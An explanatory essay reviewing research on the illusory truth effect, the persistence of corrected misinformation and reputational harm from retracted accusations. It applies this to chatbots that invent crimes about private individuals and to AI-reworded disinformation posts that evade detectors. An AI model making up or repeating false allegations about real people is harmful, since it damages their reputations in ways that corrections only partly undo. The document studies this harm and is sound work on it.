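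Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, turned this idea into an explicit model and fitted it to the data, which covered 80 statements and showed an average gain of about 4 percentage points. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point), then the model can be written like this:

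share answering "true" when new = Φ(z)

share answering "true" when repeated = Φ(z + d)

Their estimate for the push d is about 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, repetition would raise the share of people who call a statement true from 50% to about 55%, from 5% to 6.6%, or from 1% to 1.4%. A constant push fitted the data much better than three alternatives in which its size depended on plausibility (56 times better than the closest), and it also fitted a second data set best. Ye and colleagues note that some studies found no reliable effect for extremely implausible statements, as one would expect if the gain there is under half a percentage point.

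If a thousand people read an outrageous allegation twice, repetition might add four believers to the ten who would have believed it anyway. That is a small increase, but it could matter if one of the four is the accused person's employer. The model implies a bigger increase for accusations that readers find neither absurd nor certain, such as cheating a business partner. A search is also least likely to settle these accusations.

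### Truer but less shocking

*Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing repeated accusations. The researchers texted 607 Americans five headlines a day for 15 days. The headlines described corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Eight of them were false, and participants saw these between 2 and 16 times, counting a final survey. In that survey, participants rated the eight repeated headlines and eight new false ones from 0 to 100.

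Participants rated the repeated stories as truer than the new ones, with averages of 51.1 and 47.3, and as slightly less unethical, with averages of 79.4 and 80.9. Both effects grew with the number of viewings but leveled off. Participants also reported less anger about the repeated stories, which was associated with their milder judgments.

Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, found the same leniency in seven experiments with 3,301 participants, who also thought that misdeeds they had encountered before deserved less punishment. The effect disappeared when he told participants to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion. People seem to get used to a misdeed and mistake their weaker reaction for a sign that it was less serious.

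For someone falsely accused, these two effects work in opposite directions. A crude way to compare them is to treat the truth rating as a probability and multiply it by the rating of how unethical the act was. The new stories score 0.473 × 80.9 = 38.3, and the repeated ones 0.511 × 79.4 = 40.6. On this measure, the extra belief outweighs the leniency, but the repeated stories score only about 6% higher.

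The balance also depends on what the reader has to decide. Fading anger may help the accused when an old friend is deciding whether to forgive them. A landlord mainly wants to know whether the supposed fraud happened, and a 1.5-point drop in how unethical it seems is unlikely to persuade them to accept the tenant. Repetition also hasn't yet dulled the anger of anyone hearing the story for the first time.

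The study's findings may not apply to a named private individual. The researchers replaced the names of companies and people with descriptions like "tech CEO", and participants judged the acts without forming an impression of anyone in particular. A named person might attract more lasting hostility, or more sympathy.

Participants in the Dutch diary study did not believe gossip more strongly when several people had passed it on. This seems to contradict the findings above, but participants already believed nearly all the gossip, which left little room for an increase, and the threshold model predicts small gains near the top of the scale. The study also counted how many people had told the story, and experiments suggest that this number matters less than one might think.

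### The same claim in new words

A person who wants to spread a claim online often posts the same message again and again, and readers and platforms can notice the repetition. With a language model, that person can reword the message for every post with almost no effort. The wording also varies when nobody is planning a campaign, because a chatbot usually words its answer differently each time someone asks.

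Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, compared the two kinds of repetition. They took messages that people had copied and pasted in two Twitter campaigns. One campaign spread the false claim that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election, and the other spread the false claim that a powerful elite was using the covid pandemic for profit. They had ChatGPT reword each message ten times. The reworded messages, which they call "AIPasta", had a 44% more varied vocabulary and nearly the same meaning.

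The researchers divided 1,200 Americans into three groups. One read identical copies of each campaign's message, another read reworded versions, and the third read unrelated posts. In the first two groups, seven of the ten posts for each campaign repeated the message. Participants then said how much they believed the claims, how widely they thought others accepted them, and whether they would share a post.

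Neither kind of repetition clearly increased belief. On a six-point scale, the reworded messages (AIPasta) raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.29, and the identical copies raised it by 0.01. Both made the campaign's broad claim seem more widely accepted, by 1.7 points for reworded messages and 1.2 for copies. Only the increase for reworded messages was statistically significant, so the paper's summary reports this effect for AIPasta but not for copying. But the difference between the two could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that rewording works better. Copying's clearest drawback was that it made people less willing to share the posts, by 0.19 points, while rewording had no detectable effect on sharing.

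The topics may explain much of the weak results. Most people had made up their minds about these campaigns years earlier, and average belief was low. Participants also rated repeated claims without new ones alongside them. The illusory truth effect seems to depend partly on mixing the two, because people notice that a repeated claim is easier to process when they can compare it with a new one. In one unplanned analysis, the reworded messages gave a stronger impression of agreement to participants who knew less about the topic. If that holds up, private individuals would be more vulnerable to repeated accusations than these results suggest, since most readers know nothing about them.

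Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, used true but little-known news stories to avoid the problem of familiar political claims. One story was about cocaine that ended up in a grocer's bananas. Across three experiments, 718 people saw some of the stories three times, then rated those stories and new ones from 1 to 6. The repetitions differed in wording, in the number of people who appeared to be sharing the story, or in both.

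| What varied | New stories | Same wording or sharer | Different wordings or sharers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| Number of sharers | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition made the stories more believable every time, and varying the wording added nothing. The data were 8 to 12 times more likely if varying the wording has no effect than if it has one, which is moderate evidence for no effect. Repetition appears to make the idea itself easier to process, whatever words express it. Ye and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between exact repetition and repetition of the gist, though only 16 of their 366 estimates involved the gist.

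Rewording an allegation is useful to someone spreading it because it persuades readers about as well as copying does and is much harder to detect. Most of the automatic detectors that Dash and colleagues tried were little better than guessing at telling the AI's versions from the originals.

### One voice can sound like several

In the third of these experiments, Pillai and Fazio also asked what share of social media users would believe each story. Participants guessed 56% for new stories and 60% for stories that either one person had posted three times or three people had posted. One person who keeps repeating a story can therefore make it seem as widely believed as a small group can.

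This is partly because people hardly remember who told them what. When asked how many different people had shared a story, participants answered 1.8 on average when it was one person and 2.1 when it was three. Even those with the best memories believed stories from three people no more than stories from one. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*, reached the conclusion in their title for witness reports, which are more like accusations.

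Repetition can also make the source seem more credible. In *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025), Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach showed 90 people statements from 40 individuals, repeating the statements from half of those individuals. The individuals whose statements were repeated seemed more credible. In a second experiment, with 65 people, the advantage carried over to new statements from the same individuals. The effect did not appear in a third experiment, with 180 people, when participants had not first rated the statements for truth, but it appeared in a fourth, with 435 people, whether or not they had.

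The sources in these experiments were people, so we can only guess that the same would happen with a chatbot. If so, each repetition of an allegation would make the chatbot seem slightly more reliable, and the user would be more likely to believe its next claim about the same person. Repetition would be a poor reason for trust, because a chatbot can consistently repeat a claim it made up.

### Do several chatbots count as several sources?

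A careful user might put the same question to a second chatbot. Whether agreement between the two means anything depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose, as before, that a reader starts with a 1% chance that a stranger committed some offence, and that an allegation from either chatbot is 20 times likelier if it is true. If the two err independently, the likelihood ratios multiply:

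1/99 × 20 × 20 = 400/99, or about 80%

If the second chatbot would repeat the first one's allegation whether or not it was true, its answer adds no evidence and the probability stays at 17%. In an intermediate case, it might repeat the allegation 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Its answer would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, raising the probability to 40/139, or 29%.

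No one appears to have measured how often different chatbots make the same false allegation about a private individual, so nobody can say which of these figures is closest. But their errors are likely to be related, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, and chatbots that search the web may find the same page. If that page confuses two people with the same name, both chatbots can repeat the mistake. A claim that one chatbot invents can also end up on a website where another finds it. And a user who asks both "What was X convicted of?" encourages both to assume that X was convicted of something.

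Getting the same answer from the same chatbot again is even weaker evidence, because the model may produce the same guess whenever it lacks information. noyb said the false story about Holmen appeared from several accounts. If so, this may be the reason.

Agreement on details is more informative, but it is easy to misread. Two models that each made up a crime at random would rarely choose the same town, year and punishment. If they agree on all three, they probably drew on a common text. That text may correctly describe a crime the person committed, or it may be about someone with the same name or a case the person only reported on.

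Readers do not seem to distinguish reliably between independent evidence and repetition of a single source. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022), a survey of research, reports that five articles citing one source seem about as credible as five articles citing five different ones. Pillai and Fazio, however, mention experiments in which people did give more weight to independent evidence, and suggest that this is easier when the sources appear together than one at a time. A user who opens two chatbots side by side and checks which pages each one cites is therefore better able to judge whether the evidence is independent than one who half remembers seeing the allegation elsewhere.

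Disagreement between chatbots is often easier to interpret than agreement. Four rival chatbots did not repeat the false murder story about Holmen, which was good evidence against it, because at least some of them would probably have picked up the press coverage of a real trial.

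## Why do corrected claims keep influencing people?

Retracting a false claim usually weakens its influence but doesn't remove it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. They have tested retractions since the 1970s, mostly with claims about events such as fires and plane crashes. Researchers disagree about what causes the effect, and their explanations suggest different ways of writing a correction.

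### The warehouse fire

Much of the research builds on a 1994 article by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Their participants read a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In one, the fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started it. A police investigator then passes on reports that the closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Towards the end, the same investigator writes that the closet had been empty.

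Participants then answered factual questions and questions that required some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. People who had read the claim and its retraction relied on the paint and gas in their answers more than a control group whose messages said from the start that the closet was empty. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, put the difference at 1.52 standard deviations, which is very large. Both groups remembered the story about equally well.

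People probably hadn't missed the retraction. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), an earlier and shorter paper, describes a version of the experiment with 61 students. Of those who read the retraction, 80% recalled it when the questionnaire asked about corrections. Yet the retraction group as a whole gave an average of 3.40 answers consistent with the paint and gas explanation, compared with 3.88 among students whose messages contained no retraction, a difference that could easily be chance.

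### How large the effect is

Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect. Laurent and colleagues repeated the 1994 experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. People who had read the claim and its retraction gave 21.7 of their 60 points to the answers involving paint and gas, compared with 15.8 in the control group. Spreading the points evenly would have given those answers 15. The difference between the two groups was 0.69 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29.

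*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, misinformation still influenced people after a correction, but the effect was a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was barely statistically significant.

The newest figures come from a dispute about scientific misinformation. Chan and Albarracín (2023) concluded from 75 studies that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this result came from pooling two different effects: how much a correction lowers belief in a claim, and how much more people still believe the claim after the correction than people who never saw it. The pooled measure counts that remaining belief as negative,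 so a correction that undid half of the claim's effect on belief would score zero.

In their published response, *Reply to*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the pooling but also report the first effect separately. Corrections of scientific claims lowered belief by 0.39 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), though much of the belief seems to remain.

Chan and Albarracín also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions. Researchers who study corrections may leave ineffective ones unpublished, while those who study persistence may leave out cases where the corrected claim had little lasting influence. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, advises against taking any meta-analytic average at face value, because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies.

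Corrections may work better on claims about a stranger than on claims about vaccines, because people already have opinions about vaccines. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had much more effect on claims that researchers had invented (a correlation of 0.48) than on real-world misinformation (0.14). An allegation against a private individual resembles an invented claim in that readers usually have no prior opinion about it.

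Allegations are negative, which makes them harder to undo completely. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, only the negative claims still had some influence after a correction. The corrections reduced the influence of positive and negative claims equally, but the negative claims had changed attitudes more to begin with. *Did he or didn’t he?* reports mixed evidence on whether retracted accusations against people have a lasting effect.

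### A gap in the story

Johnson and Seifert propose that readers build a mental model of an event, a chain of causes that explains what happened. In the fire story, the paint and gas explain the smoke, fumes and explosions. If the closet was empty, these have no cause. Readers prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one, so they keep using the paint and gas to explain the fire.

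If this is right, a false claim should persist only when it explains something. In the experiment with 61 students, one group read that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that fitted the paint and gas, so remembering the detail was not enough to make them use it.

The explanation also implies that a correction should work better if it supplies another cause. Johnson and Seifert tested this with 81 students. Some read only that the closet had been empty, while others also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums.

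| Average number | Claim never retracted | Bare denial | Denial plus signs of arson | Signs of arson, paint and gas never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fitted the paint and gas | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Answers that fitted arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct mentions of the paint or gas | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

The bare denial made almost no difference. Students who were also given another cause gave 37% fewer answers that fitted the paint and gas than students who read the bare denial. Better memory of the retraction can't explain this, because only 75% of them recalled it, compared with 95% of the bare-denial group. However, people given another cause still mentioned the paint or gas (bottom row).

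An alternative explanation can harm someone else. In the fire story, the message about the rags and drums added that the warehouse owner denied knowing about them, which invites suspicion of the owner. In the doctoral thesis *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Connor Desai (2018) notes that mock-jury studies got similar results by introducing another suspect. Introducing another suspect is a good way to clear someone only if that suspect is guilty.

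In the experiment, readers still had a fire to explain after the correction. When a chatbot makes up a crime, readers who learn that it never happened have no event left to explain. On this account, such an allegation should be easier to retract than one that blames the wrong person for a real crime. The exception is when a reader has already used the allegation to explain something real, such as why a neighbour suddenly left his job. If the chatbot merged two people, a correction can readily provide the alternative explanation that the conviction belongs to another man of the same name.

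### A claim that comes to mind without its correction

A second explanation is that readers store both the claim and the correction in memory, but a cue such as the word "explosion" brings the claim to mind automatically, while remembering that it was false takes effort. When that effort fails, they use the claim as if nobody had corrected it.

If this explanation is right, a corrected claim should keep more influence when it is very familiar or when the reader has poor memory for context. Connor Desai reviews evidence for both. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues found in 2011 that repeating a false claim several times made it more influential after a correction. Even when the correction was also repeated, the claim kept at least as much influence as it did when both were presented once. In a 2017 study of common myths by Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, older participants were more likely than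 younger ones to go back to believing a myth after a correction.

This explanation remains possible, although the high recall of the retraction in the fire experiments seems to count against it. The students recalled the retraction when asked about corrections, but they may not have thought of it when asked about explosions. A landlord who half remembers something bad about an applicant is in a similar position, because the applicant's name won't prompt him to ask whether anyone has retracted the claim.

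The two explanations are compatible, and much of the evidence fits either. The arson explanation succeeded despite poorer recall, which favours the gap account. A 2017 brain-imaging study that Connor Desai describes also favours it. People in the study processed a sentence differently when it was a retraction, but there was little sign of a difference when they later retrieved it.

### Are people just answering the question?

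Connor Desai objects, more basically, that the questions may produce part of the effect. Someone who has to say what caused the toxic fumes, and has read of only one possible cause, may assume the experimenter wants that answer. The oily smoke and explosions also fit burning paint better than burning stationery, so the story gives readers some reason to doubt that the closet was empty.

Connor Desai's own experiments support some of this caution. She found continued influence in some stories but not in others. In one version of the fire story, a control group read about the paint and gas only in the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly" containing them had been empty. They mentioned the paint and gas about as often as people who had read the original claim first. Laurent and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the correction worked, whereas Connor Desai takes it as evidence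 that even a correction can introduce the idea.

*To be continued*, a preprint, reports six experiments with 1,446 participants and includes the reasons people gave for their answers. Participants often relied on a claim they recognised as misleading, explaining that it seemed relevant or accounted for what had happened. After a debriefing, the claim's influence fell most among those who had recognised it as misleading. This suggests that many participants were using the material they had to answer an awkward question, so counts of their answers may overstate their belief in the claim.

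Corrected claims can also keep influencing people outside the laboratory, because they too have to answer difficult questions with little good information. An employer wondering about a two-year gap in an applicant's career may well explain it with a retracted allegation of theft, even without quite believing the allegation.

### When lingering suspicion is reasonable

A reader may have good reasons to doubt a retraction, although both the gap and the memory accounts treat continued influence as an error. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2019) and *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Connor Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) argue that a rational reader should show some continued influence. How much depends on how reliable the sources of the claim and the retraction are, and on whether the second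 is independent of the first. In the earlier calculation, for example, the retraction was weaker evidence than the allegation, so it left the reader at 5% instead of 1%.

Ordinary people seem to share the assumptions behind this argument. Madsen and colleagues found that people intuitively endorsed the conditions under which continued influence is rational. In the later study, Connor Desai and colleagues found that many participants endorsed these conditions and reasoned in a sensible direction, but very few could fully revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires.

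Other evidence suggests that doubt about the retraction matters. Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, cite research by O'Rear and Radvansky in which the retracted claim continued to influence people who disbelieved the retraction more than those who believed it.

Connor Desai describes a mock trial by Kassin and Sommers (1997) in which jurors had to disregard a secretly recorded conversation. Jurors told that the recording was inaudible returned no more guilty verdicts than jurors who never learned of it. Those told that the police had obtained it illegally returned twice as many guilty verdicts. An illegal recording can still be accurate, so the jurors ignored worthless evidence but kept using evidence that might be true.

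Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested whether a claim still influences people who are certain that it is worthless, which doubt alone would not explain. Their experiments tied participants' judgments to real money. According to TEBI's *Why market narratives survive being proven wrong*, a summary on an investment site, participants rated invented companies from 0 to 100. They saw an analyst's recommendation, with or without a persuasive story, and then learned for certain whether the recommendation was related to the company. If it was unrelated, the right answer was 50, the neutral rating.

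Irrelevant recommendations without a story moved ratings by roughly one point, and those with a story moved them by about four. The stories had an effect even when participants learned before reading the information that it was irrelevant. Musolff and colleagues also found the effect in people who said the story had not influenced them, but the effect disappeared when the stories were neutral in tone.

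Four points out of 100 is a small shift, and judging a company differs from judging a person. But the shift shows that a corrected claim can keep some influence even when the correction leaves no room for doubt. An invented crime story is also very far from neutral in tone.

### Impressions that outlast their basis

The oldest experiments most closely resemble the case of a chatbot making a baseless accusation against someone. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fictional ones and told them how well they were doing. The researchers then revealed that they had assigned the scores at random. Connor Desai recounts that the scores still affected how participants rated their own performance and ability. Johnson and Seifert cite the study as also showing this effect on judgments of other people's ability.

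A random score is no evidence of ability, just as a made-up biography is no evidence of guilt. Participants who learned that their score was random should have returned to what they thought before they received it, but they did not do so fully. They may have had some reason to doubt the debriefing, because the researchers had just admitted to deceiving them, but this reason would apply equally to people with good and bad scores, so it is hard to see why the two groups should still differ much.

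A later study suggests why people can keep an impression after learning that the evidence for it was false. In 1985, Anderson and colleagues gave people data showing that risk-takers made either better or worse firefighters, then revealed that the data were made up. Participants tended to keep the theory they had formed. About half of this persistence was linked to how easily they could think of reasons why the theory might be true. Participants had come up with these reasons themselves, so learning that the data were made up did not refute them.

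Readers may connect an allegation to things they already know about the person. Someone who reads that a quiet colleague once committed fraud may remember that he never talks about his previous job and always pays in cash. Because these details are still true after the allegation is retracted, the reader can easily go on seeing them as suspicious, even though they seemed innocent before.

### What makes a correction work

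Warning people before they read a false claim helps somewhat. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) compared a detailed description of the continued influence effect with a general reminder that facts may not have been checked before publication. The detailed warning reduced reliance on retracted claims, and the general reminder was less effective. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative explanation reduced reliance further but did not eliminate it. Walter and Murphy also found that warnings had a smaller effect (r = 0.16) than rebuttals (r = 0.38) or corrections that appealed to coherence (r = 0.55).

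The source of a retraction also matters. Susmann and Wegener review a study by Guillory and Geraci in which a politician was falsely accused of taking a bribe. Retractions worked better when they came from trustworthy sources, but the source's expertise seemed to make no difference, a conclusion Ecker and Antonio supported in 2021. Susmann and Wegener point out that two of the three "experts" in the bribery study were the politician and his campaign manager, both of whom obviously wanted to clear the politician's name.

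Another experiment, with 226 people, used a version of the fire story in which a police investigator retracted the claim. He had examined either hundreds of fires or none, and in some versions he owned shares in the warehouse company. People believed the experienced investigator more than the novice, but only when the investigator owned no shares.

Readers may discount a denial from the person accused, who knows more than anyone about whether the allegation is true but has the strongest interest in denying it. A retraction from the company behind the chatbot may be more convincing, since the company is admitting its own mistake. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim. Readers who know that the company is facing a lawsuit may find its retraction less convincing.

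Another approach is to discredit the original source. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) gave 292 Americans invented news articles, one of which included a false claim that a London restaurant had closed because of vermin. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliance on the false claims averaged 6.87 with no correction and 4.11 when the articles never included the claims.

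A correction reduced reliance on the claim to 4.62, removing about 82% of the difference between people who had seen the claim and people who hadn't. Disclosing the source's conflict of interest, without calling the claim false, reduced reliance to 5.17 and removed about 62% of the difference. Doing both reduced it to 4.17, almost the same as if people had never seen the claim.

A correction can point to a chatbot's record of errors, though it has no grudge or hidden payment to expose. In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues gave 564 people four articles each, one of which warned that the source of the false claim had a history of making such claims. The warning removed about 70% of the difference when the source was a person and 58% when it was a media outlet. It also made people less willing to believe new claims from the same source. A similar warning about a chatbot would protect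 the accused but would also somewhat reduce readers' trust in its accurate answers.

Explaining how a falsehood came about may add little to a correction. Connor Desai tested corrections that attributed a false claim to an accident or a deliberate lie, and found no evidence that they worked better than plain ones. These results are a reason not to assume that a company will do better by explaining that its model had no data on someone than by only withdrawing the claim, even though in theory it should. However, none of her experiments involved a source that had no information at all.

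The format of a correction probably doesn't matter much, since Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues found that it plays only a small part in debunking misinformation (*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, 2021).

Evidence suggests that restating a false claim in a correction helps people who have already seen it, even though repetition makes claims seem truer. Connor Desai reports that Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky compared several corrections in 2017, and the ones that explicitly reminded readers of the false claim worked best. The reminder may help readers notice the conflict between what they believed and what they now know.

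A correction may introduce the allegation to people who never saw it. Connor Desai's control group started mentioning paint and gas after reading only that neither had been there. A notice to the people who received a false allegation, as noyb requested for Holmen, can therefore restate it clearly, but a public announcement would also spread it to people who hadn't heard it.

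## Does a withdrawn accusation still harm the person accused?

The experiments on fires and plane crashes measure what people believe about an event. Someone falsely accused of theft also needs to know whether people will like him, trust him and hire him once they learn the accusation was false. Several teams have measured these impressions directly. Some found that a retraction fully restored the person's reputation, while others found that part of the damage remained.

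### A student and a man called John

Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, studied something close to an allegation against a private individual. Participants read about the mostly mundane behaviour of a fictitious university student. Some also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument, and some of those later read a retraction. People who had read the retraction rated his character, and predicted his behaviour, much as if they had never heard about the slap. This held even when his name suggested a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence. Only ratings of his face, a more indirect measure, gave tentative evidence of lasting harm.

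Readers may have found the slap easy to discard because nothing else they knew about the student depended on it. In the warehouse story, by contrast, the paint and gas explained the smoke. Amy Mickelberg, Ecker and colleagues therefore ran four experiments, published in 2024 as *Does mud really stick?*, in which other details supported the allegation. In one version, participants read that a man called John had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and that someone had seen them together in a hotel lobby. Even with this support, the allegation did no detectable harm once it was retracted.

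Participants in those experiments rated John repeatedly as they read, which may have drawn their attention to the latest information, the retraction. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with about 300 Americans, in which participants gave ratings only at the end. They read 27 statements about John, supposedly based on reports from four acquaintances. Nearly all the statements were neutral, but the thirteenth accused him of something immoral and the fifteenth was consistent with the accusation. In one example, the accusation was that John had kicked his dog in the head, and the fifteenth statement was that he and his wife had taken the dog to the vet with a head injury. For one group, the nineteenth statement withdrew the accusation, beginning "RETRACTION: John did NOT". The control group read a neutral statement instead of the accusation,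 but the same fifteenth statement.

Everyone then rated John's likability on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference from the control group.

| Accusation against John | Drop in likability without a retraction | Drop remaining after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' beloved tree | 0.69 | −0.08 |

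Only the accusation about the dog left statistically significant harm, about 0.4 standard deviations. The accusation about the affair left 0.15 points of harm, which could be due to chance. In the tree experiment, readers who saw the retraction rated John very slightly more likable than the control group did.

This evidence, which Mickelberg and colleagues call mixed, looks more consistent when the remaining damage is measured as a share of the original. About a fifth remained in both the affair and the dog experiments. The dog story had initially done twice as much damage as the affair story, so a fifth of it was large enough to detect with around 100 people per group. The tree experiment fits less well. Given the margins of error, though, up to a fifth of the damage could have remained in the tree experiment, and up to half in the affair experiment.

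So the two null results are weak evidence that John fully recovered. Mickelberg and colleagues also tested whether the remaining effects were small enough to ignore, but the results were inconclusive. When they pooled the three experiments, they estimated a remaining drop of 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.35 to a rise of 0.09. Adding the earlier experiments reduced the estimated drop to 0.07, and the interval still included zero. They suggest that there may be a real effect too small for studies of this size to detect reliably.

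### Politicians cleared by the news

Experiments using claims about politicians have found lasting harm more often. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative claims continued to affect people's attitudes even when the correction came immediately. In one, people read a false claim that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. After the correction, they still rated the candidate lower than one who had not been accused.

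Later papers differ on how general this result is. *Did he or didn't he?* reports that the effect appeared only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that it disappeared only when the candidate was from the participant's own party and the participant had also deliberated before judging.

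Cohen and colleagues then ran the largest test so far, with 437 Americans in one experiment and 517 in another. They invented 27 candidates, basing each one's story on a real politician who had been falsely accused. The accusations included bribery, racism and sexual harassment. Participants read a short biography of each candidate and then two mock social media posts. The posts were an accusation and a refutation for a third of the candidates, an accusation and a neutral post for another third, and two neutral posts for the rest. The researchers varied which candidates were in each third from one participant to the next.

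The refutations were better than most falsely accused people can hope for. Each came straight after the accusation, appeared to be from a reputable and politically neutral news organisation, and explained whether the story came from a misunderstanding or a deliberate fabrication. The researchers also revised the posts over seven rounds of testing to make sure the refutations helped.

Even so, participants rated the cleared candidates lower than those whom nobody had accused. The table gives both experiments where both took the measurement.

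| When participants rated the candidates | Effect size (d) | Share of the damage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.56 and 0.50 | 26% and 24% |
| Later in the same session | 0.27 and 0.27 | 44% and 40% |
| Two days later (second experiment only) | 0.27 | 39% |

The effect size is the average drop relative to how much the drop varied between participants, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.4 in the dog experiment. The last column is the drop for refuted accusations divided by the drop for unrefuted ones, calculated using the statistical models in the paper's *Supplemental Information*.

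The cleared candidates' ratings recovered by roughly two thirds within the first session. The shares in the lower rows are larger because the damage from unrefuted accusations shrank even more, by almost 80%. Participants had 27 candidates to keep apart, and for the later ratings they saw only a banner with the candidate's face, name and office, so many had probably forgotten who had done what. There was no detectable further change over the next two days.

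Participants also chose between two candidates at a time, as in an election. In the second experiment, candidates with an unrefuted accusation won about 41% of the choices at the end of the first session. Refuted accusations had a smaller effect, which was still present two days later. In an early pilot with 150 people, cleared candidates won 46.7% of their contests against candidates who had never been accused, where 50% would mean no harm. If employers chose the same way, a cleared applicant would get about three fewer jobs in every hundred such contests. However, someone choosing between two finalists would be less likely than these participants to confuse them.

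### Did people forget the refutation?

The retrieval account of continued influence predicts that a reader who remembers the accusation but not the refutation will judge the person harshly. Cohen and colleagues tested this by asking participants to pick out the posts they had seen about each candidate from similar ones they had not. When the researchers looked only at candidates for whom a participant had identified all the posts correctly, the harm was still there, with effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.41 for the immediate ratings and 0.34 after two days.

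This makes simple forgetting an unlikely explanation. People may still have recognised the refutation when they saw it again without having thought of it while rating the candidate. That seems implausible for the immediate ratings, though, since they had read the refutation moments before. The analysis also excluded many participants because they didn't remember any candidate well enough. For the election choices in the second experiment, this left only 49 people, too few to give a clear answer.

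Forgetting may still increase the harm over time. After two days, people recognised accusations better than matching neutral posts, but they recognised refutations no better than neutral posts. No such difference appeared in the first experiment, which tested memory after about half an hour. Cohen and colleagues suspect that emotion strengthens the memory of an accusation, but they did not measure emotion.

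The immediate harm to the accused was larger among readers who said they trusted their intuitions, those who knew less about how social media work, and younger people. Political party made no difference. These tendencies were weak. Faith in intuition, the best predictor, explained about 8% of the variation between people in the first experiment and 2% in the second. None of the measures reliably predicted the harm that remained later. The result for age is a little surprising, since in the study by Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, older people were more likely than younger ones to go back to believing corrected myths.

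*Did he or didn't he?* lists a 2017 study by De keersmaecker and Roets among those that found no lasting harm to an unfamiliar person, while Cohen and colleagues cite the same study as linking lasting influence to a poorer vocabulary. Both descriptions could be right if most readers revised their impression of the person and a minority did not.

### Why the results differ

Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that an accusation survives a retraction when it fits what readers already believe about the person's group. Many people expect politicians to be corrupt, but hardly anyone has expectations about a man called John. Another study by the same team fits this idea. Participants read about a hospital patient with ambiguous symptoms who received a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression, which the researchers then clearly retracted. The label continued to worsen people's judgments of the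 patient, perhaps because of the stigma attached to mental illness. (A diagnosis is not an accusation, but the patient's reputation suffered in a similar way.)

This explanation fits the broad pattern better than the details. Ecker and Rodricks chose the student's name to evoke a stereotype, and their participants still discounted the slap. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, sharing participants' views did not protect politicians, though it should have if distrust of the other side were the cause. These politicians may even have suffered more, possibly because they had higher ratings to lose.

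The timing of the ratings explains less. If repeated ratings had hidden the harm to John, a single rating at the end should have revealed it, but it did so in only one of three experiments. Ecker and Rodricks also took their ratings at the end and found no harm. Cohen and colleagues found the most harm in ratings that participants gave directly after reading the refutation, when the refutation should have been most effective.

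The gap account, in which a claim survives because it explains something, fits the results no better. Participants who learned that John had not kicked his dog still had to explain the dog's injury, and this was the one experiment with clear lasting harm. But in the tree experiment, the supporting statement was that John was enjoying the view of the river now that his neighbours' tree was gone. That leaves at least as much to explain and implicates John directly, yet his reputation recovered completely. Mickelberg and colleagues argue that it may generally be easier to find another explanation for a person's behaviour than for a fire, because behaviour can always have many causes.

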